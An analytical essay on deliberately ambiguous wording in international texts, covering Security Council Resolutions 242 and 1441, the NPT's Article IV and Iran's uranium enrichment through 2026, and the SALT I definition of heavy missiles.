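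McHugo's better evidence comes from the British archives. Caradon added the words "in the recent conflict" to the American phrase because he needed to reassure the Arab states. Eban protested in a note that this produced "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map". He tried to have those words and the preamble's reference to conquest removed, and the American, Canadian and Danish delegates asked Caradon for the same deletions, but Caradon kept both. Anyone who argues from rejected wording therefore has to count Israel's failure to get these words removed as well as the omission of "the". The Council also left out "some", which would have been as easy to add as "all".

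On this view, the preamble matters more because the whole resolution is a single sentence and because states had abolished the right of conquest well before 1967. Lynk argues that the Council would have needed explicit words to revive that right. He and McHugo both reject an exception for wars of self-defence. Lynk also points out that the Council later repeated the principle in six more resolutions, and that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) cited it in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank.

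Despite the argument over "the", the two sides partly agree. India's delegate accepted that the parties could adjust the border by mutual agreement, and Caradon later said he had expected small changes of that kind at places such as Latrun and Tulkarm. The two readings differ when the parties don't agree. On the full reading, Israel is obliged to return all the land, so it must offer something in exchange for any part it wants to keep. On the partial reading, it can hold out for boundaries it considers secure.

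They also disagree about the order of events, which the resolution does not specify. Mali's delegate said the withdrawal must be unconditional, whereas Eban refused to withdraw without peace treaties. Inserting "all" would not have settled the order. The full-withdrawal reading has the better legal case on territory, since an ambiguous phrase is a weak basis for an exception to the ban on conquest, but it sets no deadline for Israel to leave.

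### Do the two language versions settle it?

English and French were the Council's only working languages in 1967. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* (1977), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that the two versions are equally authentic, even though Caradon's delegation drafted the resolution in English. Lynk reasons that the Vienna Convention's rule on reconciling language versions then favors full withdrawal, because the English permits either full or partial withdrawal and the French seems to permit only full withdrawal.

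Lapidoth cites legal authority for giving more weight to the language in which a text was negotiated. In 1925, for example, the Permanent Court of International Justice interpreted a convention on exchanging Greek and Turkish populations by looking to French, the language in which it was drafted. Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official in 1967, recalled that when the British and American governments queried the French text, they were told that French allowed no other wording. That claim is grammatically doubtful, because "de territoires occupés" would have been indefinite.

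The rules on multilingual texts therefore favour full withdrawal but don't settle the question. They are rules for treaties, so lawyers can apply them to a resolution only by analogy. They also rest on the presumption that both versions have the same meaning, which may be untrue of Resolution 242. De Lacharrière, whom Byers quotes, reported that some delegations would accept only the English version and others only the French. If so, the difference between the versions was a condition of the vote, and an interpreter who removes it enforces an agreement that the Council didn't make. The 1977 note, which takes no side on withdrawal, concludes that the records don't show what the Council intended on this point.

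### What Resolution 242 made possible

Resolution 242 gave the Secretary-General's representative a mandate that all fifteen Council members supported, and it gave the parties a text that each could cite. In 1967 most members regarded it as a recommendation. After the 1973 war, the Council called on the parties to implement it, in language that McHugo and others consider binding. It later served as the basis for the Camp David accords of 1978, the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, and the Madrid conference of 1991. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization then accepted it in the Oslo Accords.

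The 1979 treaty shows how the open clause could work as its defenders hoped. It refers to Resolution 242 but does not reuse the disputed phrase. In the passage that Lynk quotes, Israel undertakes to withdraw all its forces and civilians from Sinai "behind the international boundary between Egypt and mandated Palestine". This was far more precise than "territories", but the two countries still disagreed about where some of the boundary pillars stood, so Israel kept Taba when it left the rest of Sinai in 1982. An arbitral tribunal settled that dispute in 1988, and Israel handed Taba over in 1989. Egypt could tell its public that it had recovered all its land, and Israel had a peace treaty, without either having to concede what "territories" meant anywhere else.

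Resolution 242 did far less for the Palestinians. It does not name them and refers only to "the refugee problem", as Syria's delegate complained on the day of the vote. Israel's treaties with Egypt and Jordan left the status of the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza open. When Lynk wrote, forty years after the vote, Sinai was the only one of the five territories that Israel had returned in full under the resolution. He thinks the most lasting effect of the ambiguity was to let Israel claim compliance while continuing to occupy and settle the land it valued most.

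Even so, Lynk calls it shallow to blame constructive ambiguity for the failure. In the 1970s and 1980s the Council adopted clear resolutions on Jerusalem, the Golan Heights and the settlements, and Israel evaded or defied those too. This is strong evidence that the words "all the territories" would not have been enough to make Israel withdraw from the West Bank. But it doesn't show that the ambiguity was harmless, because while the meaning is disputed, the side that holds the land can act on its own reading and the other side can only argue. Before the Council voted on Resolution 242, the Syrian delegate was citing newspaper reports of new Israeli settlements in Sinai and on the Golan Heights.

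### Did Resolution 1441 authorise the invasion of Iraq?

The dispute over Iraq concerned three resolutions. In Resolution 678 (1990), the Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. In Resolution 687 (1991), it set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. In Resolution 1441 (2002), it found that Iraq had not fully complied, sent inspectors back with greater powers and offered Iraq "a final opportunity" to do so. In March 2003, the United States and Britain invaded without another resolution.

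According to Byers, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued that month that Resolution 687 had suspended but not ended the authority to use force under Resolution 678, and that a material breach of the ceasefire terms would revive it. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach, gave it one more chance and decided that any further failure would be another breach. On this view, Iraq failed again and so revived the authority. Resolution 1441 did not need to authorise a war because the Council had already done so in 1990.

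Opponents deny the first step. They argue that Resolution 687 ended the old authority, since the Council decided there to take "such further steps as may be required" itself. They add that the ceasefire was an agreement between Iraq and the Council, so a breach gave individual members of the 1991 coalition no right to resume the war. The two sides also read the main phrases of Resolution 1441 differently:

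| Resolution 1441 | Reading for authority | Reading against |
|---|---|---|
| The preamble recalls Resolution 678 | The old authority is still available | The Council is only listing past resolutions |
| Iraq is in "material breach" | A breach revives the authority to use force | The Council gives the breach no legal consequence |
| Iraq risks "serious consequences" | After a final opportunity, this warns of force | The accepted formula is "all necessary means" |
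| The Council will meet to "consider" the situation | It must discuss a failure but need not decide anything | It keeps the next step for itself |

"Material breach" comes from the law of treaties, where a serious violation by one party can release the others. It had no settled meaning in UN law, but every Council member knew what Washington and London took it to imply, because an American government lawyer had set out that view publicly by 1998. Members who disagreed could have insisted on a sentence rejecting that view, and those who wanted war could have insisted on "all necessary means", the words the Council traditionally uses to authorise force. After the vote, representatives of every member, including the United States and Britain, said publicly that the resolution contained no "automaticity". This helps the opponents' case, but less than it seems to, because a government can deny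 that war follows automatically and still think it may choose war after a discussion.

Britain relied mainly on the verb "consider" in Resolution 1441. Several members had wanted the resolution to require a further *decision* by the Council, but they did not get it. Britain argued, as Israel did about "all" in Resolution 242, that the negotiators had discussed a word and left it out, so the duty does not exist. The reply is that "all necessary means" is also missing from Resolution 1441, just as "some" is missing from Resolution 242. Since each side can point to words that the other failed to obtain, the result depends on what the interpreter presumes when a text leaves something out.

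### Which presumption applies?

International law has no agreed presumption for interpreting Council resolutions. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ told interpreters to consider a resolution's terms, the discussions behind it, the relevant Charter provisions and any other useful circumstances, but did not rank them. Wood gives more weight to what the Council was trying to achieve than to small points of language. On this approach, if the Council identifies a threat and sets conditions that a state then defies, it is easy to conclude that the Council meant its demands to be enforceable. The German jurist Jochen Frowein starts from the position of the target state, which had no part in the drafting. In his view, a resolution that overrides a state's sovereignty to this degree can authorise force only if it does so clearly.

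Byers prefers the stricter approach but regards both as plausible. The history of Resolution 242 gives some reason to doubt his view that such differences in method help explain the split over Iraq. Byers says the United States is unusually inclined to put purpose above literal wording. Yet Rostow and Goldberg, writing after they had left office, defended the partial reading of Resolution 242 by pointing to words missing from the text. McHugo applies Wood's approach to the same resolution and concludes that it requires full withdrawal. Governments and their former officials seem at least partly to choose the method that suits the case. During the Kosovo crisis of 1999, the American secretary of state advised Britain's foreign secretary to "get new lawyers" after he said that his had problems with using force without UN approval.

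### Was the ambiguity intended?

Byers's main evidence is the text itself. Governments spent eight weeks trying either to secure an authorisation or to prevent one, yet they left good arguments on both sides when a few words would have ruled out either. He also cites press reports that France's ambassador in Washington, Jean-David Levitte, urged the White House in February 2003 to drop the second resolution Britain was seeking. Levitte reportedly argued that the legality would be hazy if the Americans went to war without asking again, but that if they asked and failed, it "would be in no doubt". In another account, he told Vice-President Cheney that the two countries should "agree to disagree".

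These conversations took place three months after the vote, so they show that France was willing to accept the ambiguity, not that it had planned it. The failed attempt to require a further decision is better evidence of what governments understood when they voted in November. Those that asked for the requirement and then voted for a text without it must have known that the text left open whether a further decision was needed.

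### Did it protect the general rules on force?

Byers's more ambitious claim is that opponents of the war accepted such a text to "de-legalize" the question and so protect the general rules. In June 2002, President Bush had asserted a right to act in self-defence against threats that were still developing, which went well beyond the traditional rule on imminent attack. If the United States had invaded Iraq on that ground alone, it might have changed the rule for every state if it won wide support, and weakened the rule even if it didn't. Resolution 1441 gave Washington a different argument, about three resolutions that concerned only Iraq, which did not affect the rule on self-defence.

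France and Russia had a particular interest in this outcome. Their vetoes would have been worth much less if powerful states had stopped coming to the Council, and Bush had warned that the UN would become irrelevant if it failed to act.

Later events lend the claim some support. Britain did defend the invasion as an exercise of Council authority, and its argument, even if wrong, gave other states no justification for attacking a possible future threat. The Council also continued to function, adopting Resolutions 1483 and 1511 on post-war Iraq in May and October 2003. Byers reports that members worded both tightly so that nobody could present them as retroactively approving the war. But this caution was also a drawback of the earlier ambiguity, because states that had accepted open wording in 2002 now expected others to exploit it.

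As a further drawback, Byers acknowledges that the United States and Britain may have widened the range of arguments that governments can plausibly make about Council resolutions. The general rule on self-defence survived, but the rules for interpreting an authorisation became looser, and powerful states have the most to gain from that. Lawyers also went on arguing about whether the war was legal, and when no weapons turned up, even people who accepted the British reading could ask whether Britain and the United States had relied on it properly.

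In his 2021 update, *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers finds five forms of constructive ambiguity in Council resolutions on the use of force, including Resolution 1973 on Libya (2011) and Resolution 2249 on Syria and Iraq (2015). The caution of 2003 evidently did not last. These later cases show that the Council still found the technique useful, but they do not show that it protects the rules, as Byers claims. Resolution 2249 even suggests the opposite. It called for "all necessary measures" against Islamic State without saying that the Council authorised them, and several governments that bombed the group in Syria also relied on a broad doctrine of self-defence. Ambiguous wording did not keep that doctrine out of use. It may have done so in 2003, but nobody can know how the United States would have justified the war without Resolution 1441.

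### Why one text lasted longer

Resolution 1441 delayed war by a little over four months. Inspectors returned to Iraq, and France and Russia, to which Iraq owed large debts, gained some chance of avoiding a war. Britain gained a legal argument to use at home, and the United States kept an ally whose support mattered to American voters. In one poll, 77% of Americans said the United States absolutely needed Britain in a war with Iraq. Syria, then a Council member, could placate Washington without openly giving in. Iraq gained only the delay and the chance to comply.

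Resolution 242 remained in use for decades, but its benefits were just as uneven. Israel gained time and a stronger bargaining position, Egypt eventually recovered Sinai, and the Palestinians got a principle they could cite but not enforce.

How long each wording lasted had much to do with what it left open. Resolution 242 left open a question about territory, which negotiators can divide. Egypt and Israel could agree on one border and leave the others for later, so a more precise term replaced the open one in Sinai while the rest of the resolution stayed as it was. Resolution 1441 left open whether an invasion was authorised, which could not be settled in parts, and in 2003 the United States had troops ready and was unwilling to wait. Only the second resolution could have replaced the open wording, and according to leaked drafts, even that would not have explicitly authorised force.

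## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty give a right to enrich uranium?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, less than eight months after the Security Council adopted Resolution 242. Like the resolution, it was accepted partly because of something the drafters left out. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars all other members from having them. In return, Article IV protects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", provided they do so "in conformity with Articles I and II". The article doesn't mention enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium and can produce either reactor fuel or weapon material.

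Article I forbids the five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. Under Article II, the others may not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them. The qualifier therefore bars a state from passing off weapons work as peaceful, but it doesn't define where manufacture begins between a uranium mine and a finished bomb. It also leaves out Article III, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The members partly fixed this omission at their review conferences in 1995 and 2000 by adopting texts that tie the right to Article III as well. The 2000 text adds that members should respect each country's fuel-cycle policies, which is about as close as they came to mentioning enrichment.

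### Why the drafters left enrichment out

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty and presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. They could not easily have banned enrichment. Only the five nuclear-weapon states then ran large enrichment plants, and West Germany, Japan and Italy, whose membership mattered a great deal, feared that the treaty would lock in that commercial lead. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were already developing gas centrifuges, and on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT entered into force, they signed a treaty to enrich uranium together. A ban would have required West Germany and the Netherlands to give up an industry they were about to start.

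Naming enrichment as a right would have caused a different problem, because the technology was secret and a named right would probably have encouraged other states to demand it. In September 1967 Mexico proposed a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the two sponsors accepted part of the idea. In February 1968 Spain asked for broader wording that covered the entire technology of reactors and fuels, which the sponsors did not adopt. Spain's failure is weak evidence about whether a state may build its own enrichment equipment, though opponents of a right to enrich often cite it. Spain was asking other states to share their technology, so the episode mainly shows that suppliers refused any duty to supply fuel-making equipment.

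The delegates knew roughly what they were leaving open. Sweden's Alva Myrdal had told the committee in 1966 that the way to a bomb was a long ladder with many rungs, and that the practical question was which rung to block. On 10 July 1968, nine days after the signing ceremony, William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II as long as it was under safeguards, though facts pointing to a weapons purpose would tend to show a violation. His statement was unilateral, but it shows that the treaty's omission of enrichment was not an oversight.

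### Three readings of Article IV

| Reading | Main holders | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A full right | Iran | A state may enrich to any level for a peaceful purpose |
| A conditional right | Broadly, Britain, France and Germany | A state that breaks its obligations must restore confidence before it enriches |
| No specific right | The United States | Enrichment depends on what other governments will accept |

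In October 2026 Russia's envoy to the IAEA said that Iran had an "inalienable right" to its nuclear programme, according to *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

The rest of the treaty offers better evidence for the Iranian reading than the word "inalienable" does. Article III sets conditions for supplying states without nuclear weapons, "for peaceful purposes", with equipment for "the processing, use or production of special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium. The drafters would hardly have set such conditions if those states could never enrich. Later practice also supports the Iranian reading, since Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty. In 2004 President Bush complained of a "loophole" that allowed regimes to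 produce bomb material under cover of civilian programmes, which concedes that the treaty does not ban enrichment as such.

The American reading starts from the first words of Article IV, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting". These words preserve a right that states already had and do not create a new one. In 2013 Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator with Iran, told senators that the article does not mention enrichment. This reading is compatible with Foster's testimony, because a state can be free to do something without others having to recognise or assist it. For example, a homeowner may be free to build a garage, but the neighbours don't have to lend the tools and the council may still forbid it.

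That last possibility is the practical basis of the conditional reading. From 2006 the Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over rights under other treaties. The Christian Science Monitor's *NPT 101* described the position as a right to enrich for energy set against the Council's demands. The conditional reading also has a gap, because Article IV doesn't say who decides that a state has broken Article II, or how a state that has lost the right gets it back.

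The treaty's text and states' practice allow a member without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium under safeguards for a genuinely peaceful purpose. Iran goes too far when it treats this as a freedom that the UN Security Council cannot restrict. If the United States means that such a state needs permission to enrich even when the Council has not ordered it to stop, that position also goes too far.

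### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a weapon

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 collect nearer the centre. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. The same machines can enrich natural uranium into reactor fuel or enrich that fuel further into weapon material. Operators must change the feed and often the piping between the machines, but they need no new technology.

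Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, or one atom in 140. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapon designers typically want about 90%. Enriching to 3.67% removes about 113 of the 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, leaving only 26. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is therefore done by the time the uranium is suitable for a power station.

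Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). A kilogram of uranium with a share *x* of uranium-235 is assigned the value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. The work in any step is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the value of the feed. The table applies the formula to 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's yardstick for one weapon. It assumes that the first step leaves waste at 0.3% uranium-235 and that the plant reuses the richer waste from the later steps.

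| Step | Work (SWU) | Share of all the work done by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Natural to 3.67% | 3,900 | 73% |
| 3.67% to 20% | 1,170 | 95% |
| 20% to 60% | 225 | 99% |
| 60% to 90% | 60 | 100% |

Real plants are less efficient, but the pattern is the same. A state that stockpiles fuel-grade uranium for a civilian purpose has done nearly three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. At 20%, a level used in research reactors and medicine, it has done about 95%. In its last estimate before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 441 kg. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

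### Iran and the deals of 2013 and 2015

Iran's dispute with the IAEA began over secrecy. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and in 2005 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran did not declare a second plant, at Fordow, until September 2009. The Christian Science Monitor reported that inspectors then found it at an advanced stage of construction.

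In November 2013 Iran signed an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It stated that a final agreement would involve "a mutually defined enrichment programme" with practical limits. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the powers had recognised their nuclear rights. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, said the document did not say Iran had a right to enrich. Both could defend their accounts because "mutually defined" was consistent with either one. Iran could be agreeing to limit how it used an existing right, or getting permission for a programme it had no right to run. The programme would be the same size either way.

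The disagreement did little harm in the meantime because the parties had specified what Iran would do. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted or converted its 20% enriched uranium, and did not install more centrifuges.

The final deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), extended this approach. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride for fifteen years, and to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz for ten. The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of the 840 kg needed for one weapon by the calculation above. The parties repeated that Iran would enjoy its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT, again without saying whether that included enrichment, and declared that the deal set no precedent for rights under the treaty. This is close to the kind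 of agreement Sunstein describes, in which people settle what to do without settling the principle.

Iran continued to treat the limits as voluntary. Crisis Group quoted Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, as saying that the country could drop the 300 kg limit whenever it decided and enrich to any level it wished. But the United States left the deal first, in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran International, an opposition-leaning broadcaster based in London, has reported that Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits in 2019. Numerical limits such as 3.67% were unambiguous and made Iran's breach easy to measure, but they could not keep the United States in the deal or settle whether its departure excused Iran.

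### The Islamabad memorandum of June 2026

In February 2026 the two governments were still far apart on practical matters. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported that the Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand its enriched uranium to the United States and accept terms that never expired. Iran refused to send the uranium abroad or end enrichment for good, but offered to pause enrichment for some years or reduce it to 1.5%. On 28 February, two days after that report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A ceasefire mediated by Pakistan followed on 8 April.

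On 17 June, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a fourteen-paragraph memorandum. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces a leaked copy. Its nuclear paragraph matches almost word for word the version an American official read aloud to reporters, which Axios' *READ* (2026) transcribed. The two sides were therefore disagreeing about essentially the same English text.

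| Subject | What the memorandum settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium (paragraph 8) | At least "down blending on-site" under IAEA supervision | The mechanism, the schedule, the final level and where the material goes |
| Enrichment (paragraph 8) | The parties will "discuss the issue" | Whether Iran may enrich at all |
| Nuclear programme until a final deal (paragraph 9) | Iran maintains the "current status quo" | What the status quo is |
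| American forces (paragraph 4) | They leave the "proximity" of Iran within 30 days after a final deal | How far they must go |
| Scope of the talks (paragraph 13) | "Exclusively" the paragraphs other than 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11 | Whether the United States has done enough for talks to begin |

"Proximity" is a vague term. It clearly covers an American aircraft carrier just off the Iranian coast and clearly excludes a base in Texas. But the US naval base in Bahrain is about 200 km from Iran across the Gulf, and the text gives no distance for deciding whether it counts. The word caused little trouble because the duty depended on a final deal that was never reached.

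The "status quo" was harder to leave undefined. Shelton (2025), in *Iran foreign minister says Tehran not enriching uranium*, reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching, while American news outlets described building work near Natanz. Iran had also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, so it could promise to maintain the status quo without any inspector being able to establish what that was.

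The wording on enriched uranium is more skilful. "Minimum" let Washington demand more than dilution, and "on-site" let Tehran say that the uranium would stay in Iran. The paragraph also ties the timing to the schedule for lifting sanctions, which the parties had not yet written. It gives no percentage, so dilution from 60% to 20% would arguably count, although about 95% of the enrichment work has already been done at 20%. *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, a statement by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, described below 5% as the sensible target.

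Even then, it would matter where the uranium was kept. Diluting 441 kg of uranium at 60% with natural uranium yields almost nine tonnes at 3.67%, more than forty times the stock that the 2015 deal allowed. Turning this material into a weapon would take Iran over twenty times as much work as starting from 60%, which would give much more warning time. But Iran would still have enough fuel-grade uranium for about ten weapons, so the United States would have a reason to want it out of the country, even though Iran could fairly say that the text required only dilution.

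### What each side said it had signed

Iran had given its interpretation before the signing. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*, of 12 June, quoted the official Iranian news agency as saying that Tehran would press in the coming talks for the right to enrich and for keeping its enriched material. Israel said Trump had promised that Iran would not keep it. Araghchi said the two sides would settle the nuclear terms during the sixty days of talks.

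American officials emphasised what Iran had to give up. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported them as saying that Iran must "at minimum" dilute its uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. The day after the signature, Vice-President Vance said that a final deal would bar enrichment, destroy the stocks and cap the range of Iran's missiles, according to Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026). The memorandum does not require an end to enrichment and never mentions missiles. Since paragraph 13 confines the talks to matters already in the memorandum, Iran could have refused to discuss missiles.

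Trump himself had sounded more flexible, suggesting in a newspaper interview on 14 June that he would accept a fifteen-year suspension of enrichment (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one. On this point the two governments were arguing about length, on which they could have compromised, and neither had to mention Article IV.

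The United States and Iran disagreed even about what had happened at their meetings. After the first round of talks in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, Vance spoke of good progress on nuclear matters, while Iran's foreign ministry said there had been "no discussion of details". The IAEA's director general said inspections would take place, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites and that a final agreement would deal with inspections.

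### How the truce failed

About two weeks after the memorandum was announced, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. The negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, but heavier fighting resumed the following week. By 15 July the fighting had broken the truce and the two countries were exchanging strikes over control of the strait, UN News reported in Global Issues' *Gulf crisis* (2026).

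The memorandum's wording on the strait was open to interpretation. In paragraph 5, Iran promised its "best efforts" to secure safe passage for commercial ships, without charge "for 60 days only", and agreed to discuss the waterway's future administration with Oman. Trump had announced that the strait would be permanently toll-free. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's foreign ministry said that it could still charge for services. The words "for 60 days only" favour Iran's position. Yet paragraph 13 removes paragraph 5, among others, from the talks, so the parties had left the strait's future unsettled and off their agenda.

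The sixty days ended on 17 August without a deal. At the end of August the United States and Iran were not holding talks on ending the conflict, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026), and Washington was adding sanctions. In September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran said it had fired missiles at an American base in Jordan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Between United States and Iran* (2026) describes the two sides as trading strikes over alleged violations.

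Diplomacy resumed in October but was hampered by the questions that the memorandum had put off. Vance called for "meaningful" Iranian cuts, and Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step. On 11 November RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported in *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* that Tehran had again refused to transfer its uranium abroad. Ten days later the talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

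In early December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for US acceptance of its right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes (Jerusalem Post, *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*). He put that right at "three point something percent" without explaining the figure, which probably came from the 2015 deal. Iran's mission in Vienna objected that the NPT sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes, and gave 20% for medical isotopes and higher levels for naval propulsion as examples (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment*, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

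Iran was right that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment. Its second example, naval propulsion, is weaker because it usually means powering warships and submarines, which is peaceful only in the sense that it involves no nuclear explosion. If any plausible purpose justifies any level of enrichment, the "peaceful purposes" condition in Article IV restrains a state only once others can prove what it intends.

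On 6 December Araghchi said the path of diplomacy was "not closed", according to Xinhua, China's state news agency (*Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). He said the United States had to choose between negotiation and military action. At that point the two countries had no final agreement, and the stockpile and the strait remained in dispute.

### What the open clause bought and what it cost

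Article IV helped make the NPT nearly universal. West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976, all industrial states that could have built nuclear weapons. Only India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan and North Korea, which withdrew, are now outside it. States also had other reasons to join, including American pressure and alliance guarantees. But if the treaty had explicitly banned enrichment, West Germany and the Netherlands might well have refused to join and to accept the inspections that come with membership.

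The treaty lets states lawfully do most of the work needed for a bomb. Article X also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so a government could build up its plants and stocks of nuclear material as a member and then leave. This is a drawback even if everyone agrees on what Article IV means, and anyone drafting a comparable right to peaceful AI would have to consider the same danger.

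The ambiguity also makes negotiations with Iran harder. A government that recognizes Iran's right to enrich recognizes the same right for every other member of the treaty, while an Iranian government that accepts a permanent ban would appear to give up a right it has called inalienable. The 2013 and 2015 deals show that negotiators can avoid this dispute by agreeing on how many centrifuges Iran may run, how much enriched uranium it may keep and how long the limits last. The treaty's wording is therefore probably not the main reason for the failure to agree since then.

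Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have enriched uranium under Article IV without anything like the Iranian crisis. Iran differs from them in its record of concealment and in its enemies. Hiding a plant breaks inspection duties that are far clearer than Article IV, and in 2023 the IAEA was still dissatisfied with Iran's explanations for traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Clearer wording on enrichment would not have made those traces less suspicious. But an explicit ban might have simplified the early response to the discovery of the plant at Natanz, which would have been illegal whatever its purpose.

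Hostility between the United States and Iran did damage separate from that caused by the treaty's ambiguity. The United States left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with its precise limits. In 2026 it attacked Iran during negotiations on new limits. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) stresses this timing and calls the attack illegal. A government that has seen precise promises fail in this way has less reason to trade its stockpile for new ones.

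The same distinction applies to the memorandum. *The Peace That Was Not One*, an opinion piece from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the text postponed the central nuclear questions and risked permanent "diplomatic incompletion". The later deadlock over the stockpile bears out the first claim. But the truce broke down over attacks on shipping before the nuclear talks had got far, and a clearer paragraph on uranium would not have prevented that. Clearer wording might have kept the two governments from agreeing on a memorandum at all, since Iran refused to send its uranium abroad in February and was still refusing in November. The open wording gave them a few weeks to negotiate, but neither changed its position on where the uranium should go.

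## How did open wording cause disputes in nuclear arms treaties?

The arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were far more detailed than the NPT, with definitions, numbers and annexes, yet the two countries still accused each other of breaking them. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) trace many of the early complaints to vague or ambiguous treaty language.

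On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. Both contained gaps that began to matter once new weapons appeared.

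### The missile between light and heavy

The Interim Agreement limits launchers instead of missiles because silos can be counted in satellite photographs. But a silo count does not show how large the missiles are, and American officials worried about the SS-9, the biggest Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Article II bars both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the agreement does not define "light" or "heavy".

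American negotiators had proposed classing ICBMs as light or heavy by whether their volume exceeded 70 cubic metres, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a definition. On the day of signature, the Americans therefore made a unilateral statement, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, a copy of the agreement with its side documents. They said they regretted the refusal and would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. This was vaguer than their proposal because it gave no figure for "significantly".

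Shortly after the agreement entered into force, the Soviet Union began testing and deploying the SS-19. It was heavier than the SS-11, previously the heaviest light missile, but lighter than the SS-9. In *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, Koplow (1989) calls it a "middle" case. The SS-19 was also the first large Soviet ICBM to fly with several warheads.

Some members of Congress were furious. The US government raised the SS-19 with Soviet officials but eventually acknowledged that the missile was not a violation, because Moscow had never accepted the American definition. Washington could not easily argue that a unilateral statement bound the other side, because the American delegation had twice rejected a Soviet one. In that statement, made nine days before the signing, the Soviet delegation claimed a right to more missile submarines if America's NATO allies built more.

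The two governments knowingly left "heavy" undefined. The Soviet Union refused a definition to protect the SS-19, which it was already developing, and the Americans knew about the missile. The delegations had discussed the definition and failed to agree on one, so haste doesn't explain the omission. Haste may explain other unresolved points in the agreement. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* describes Kissinger settling the last technical issues at the summit without technical experts, under a deadline he had set himself.

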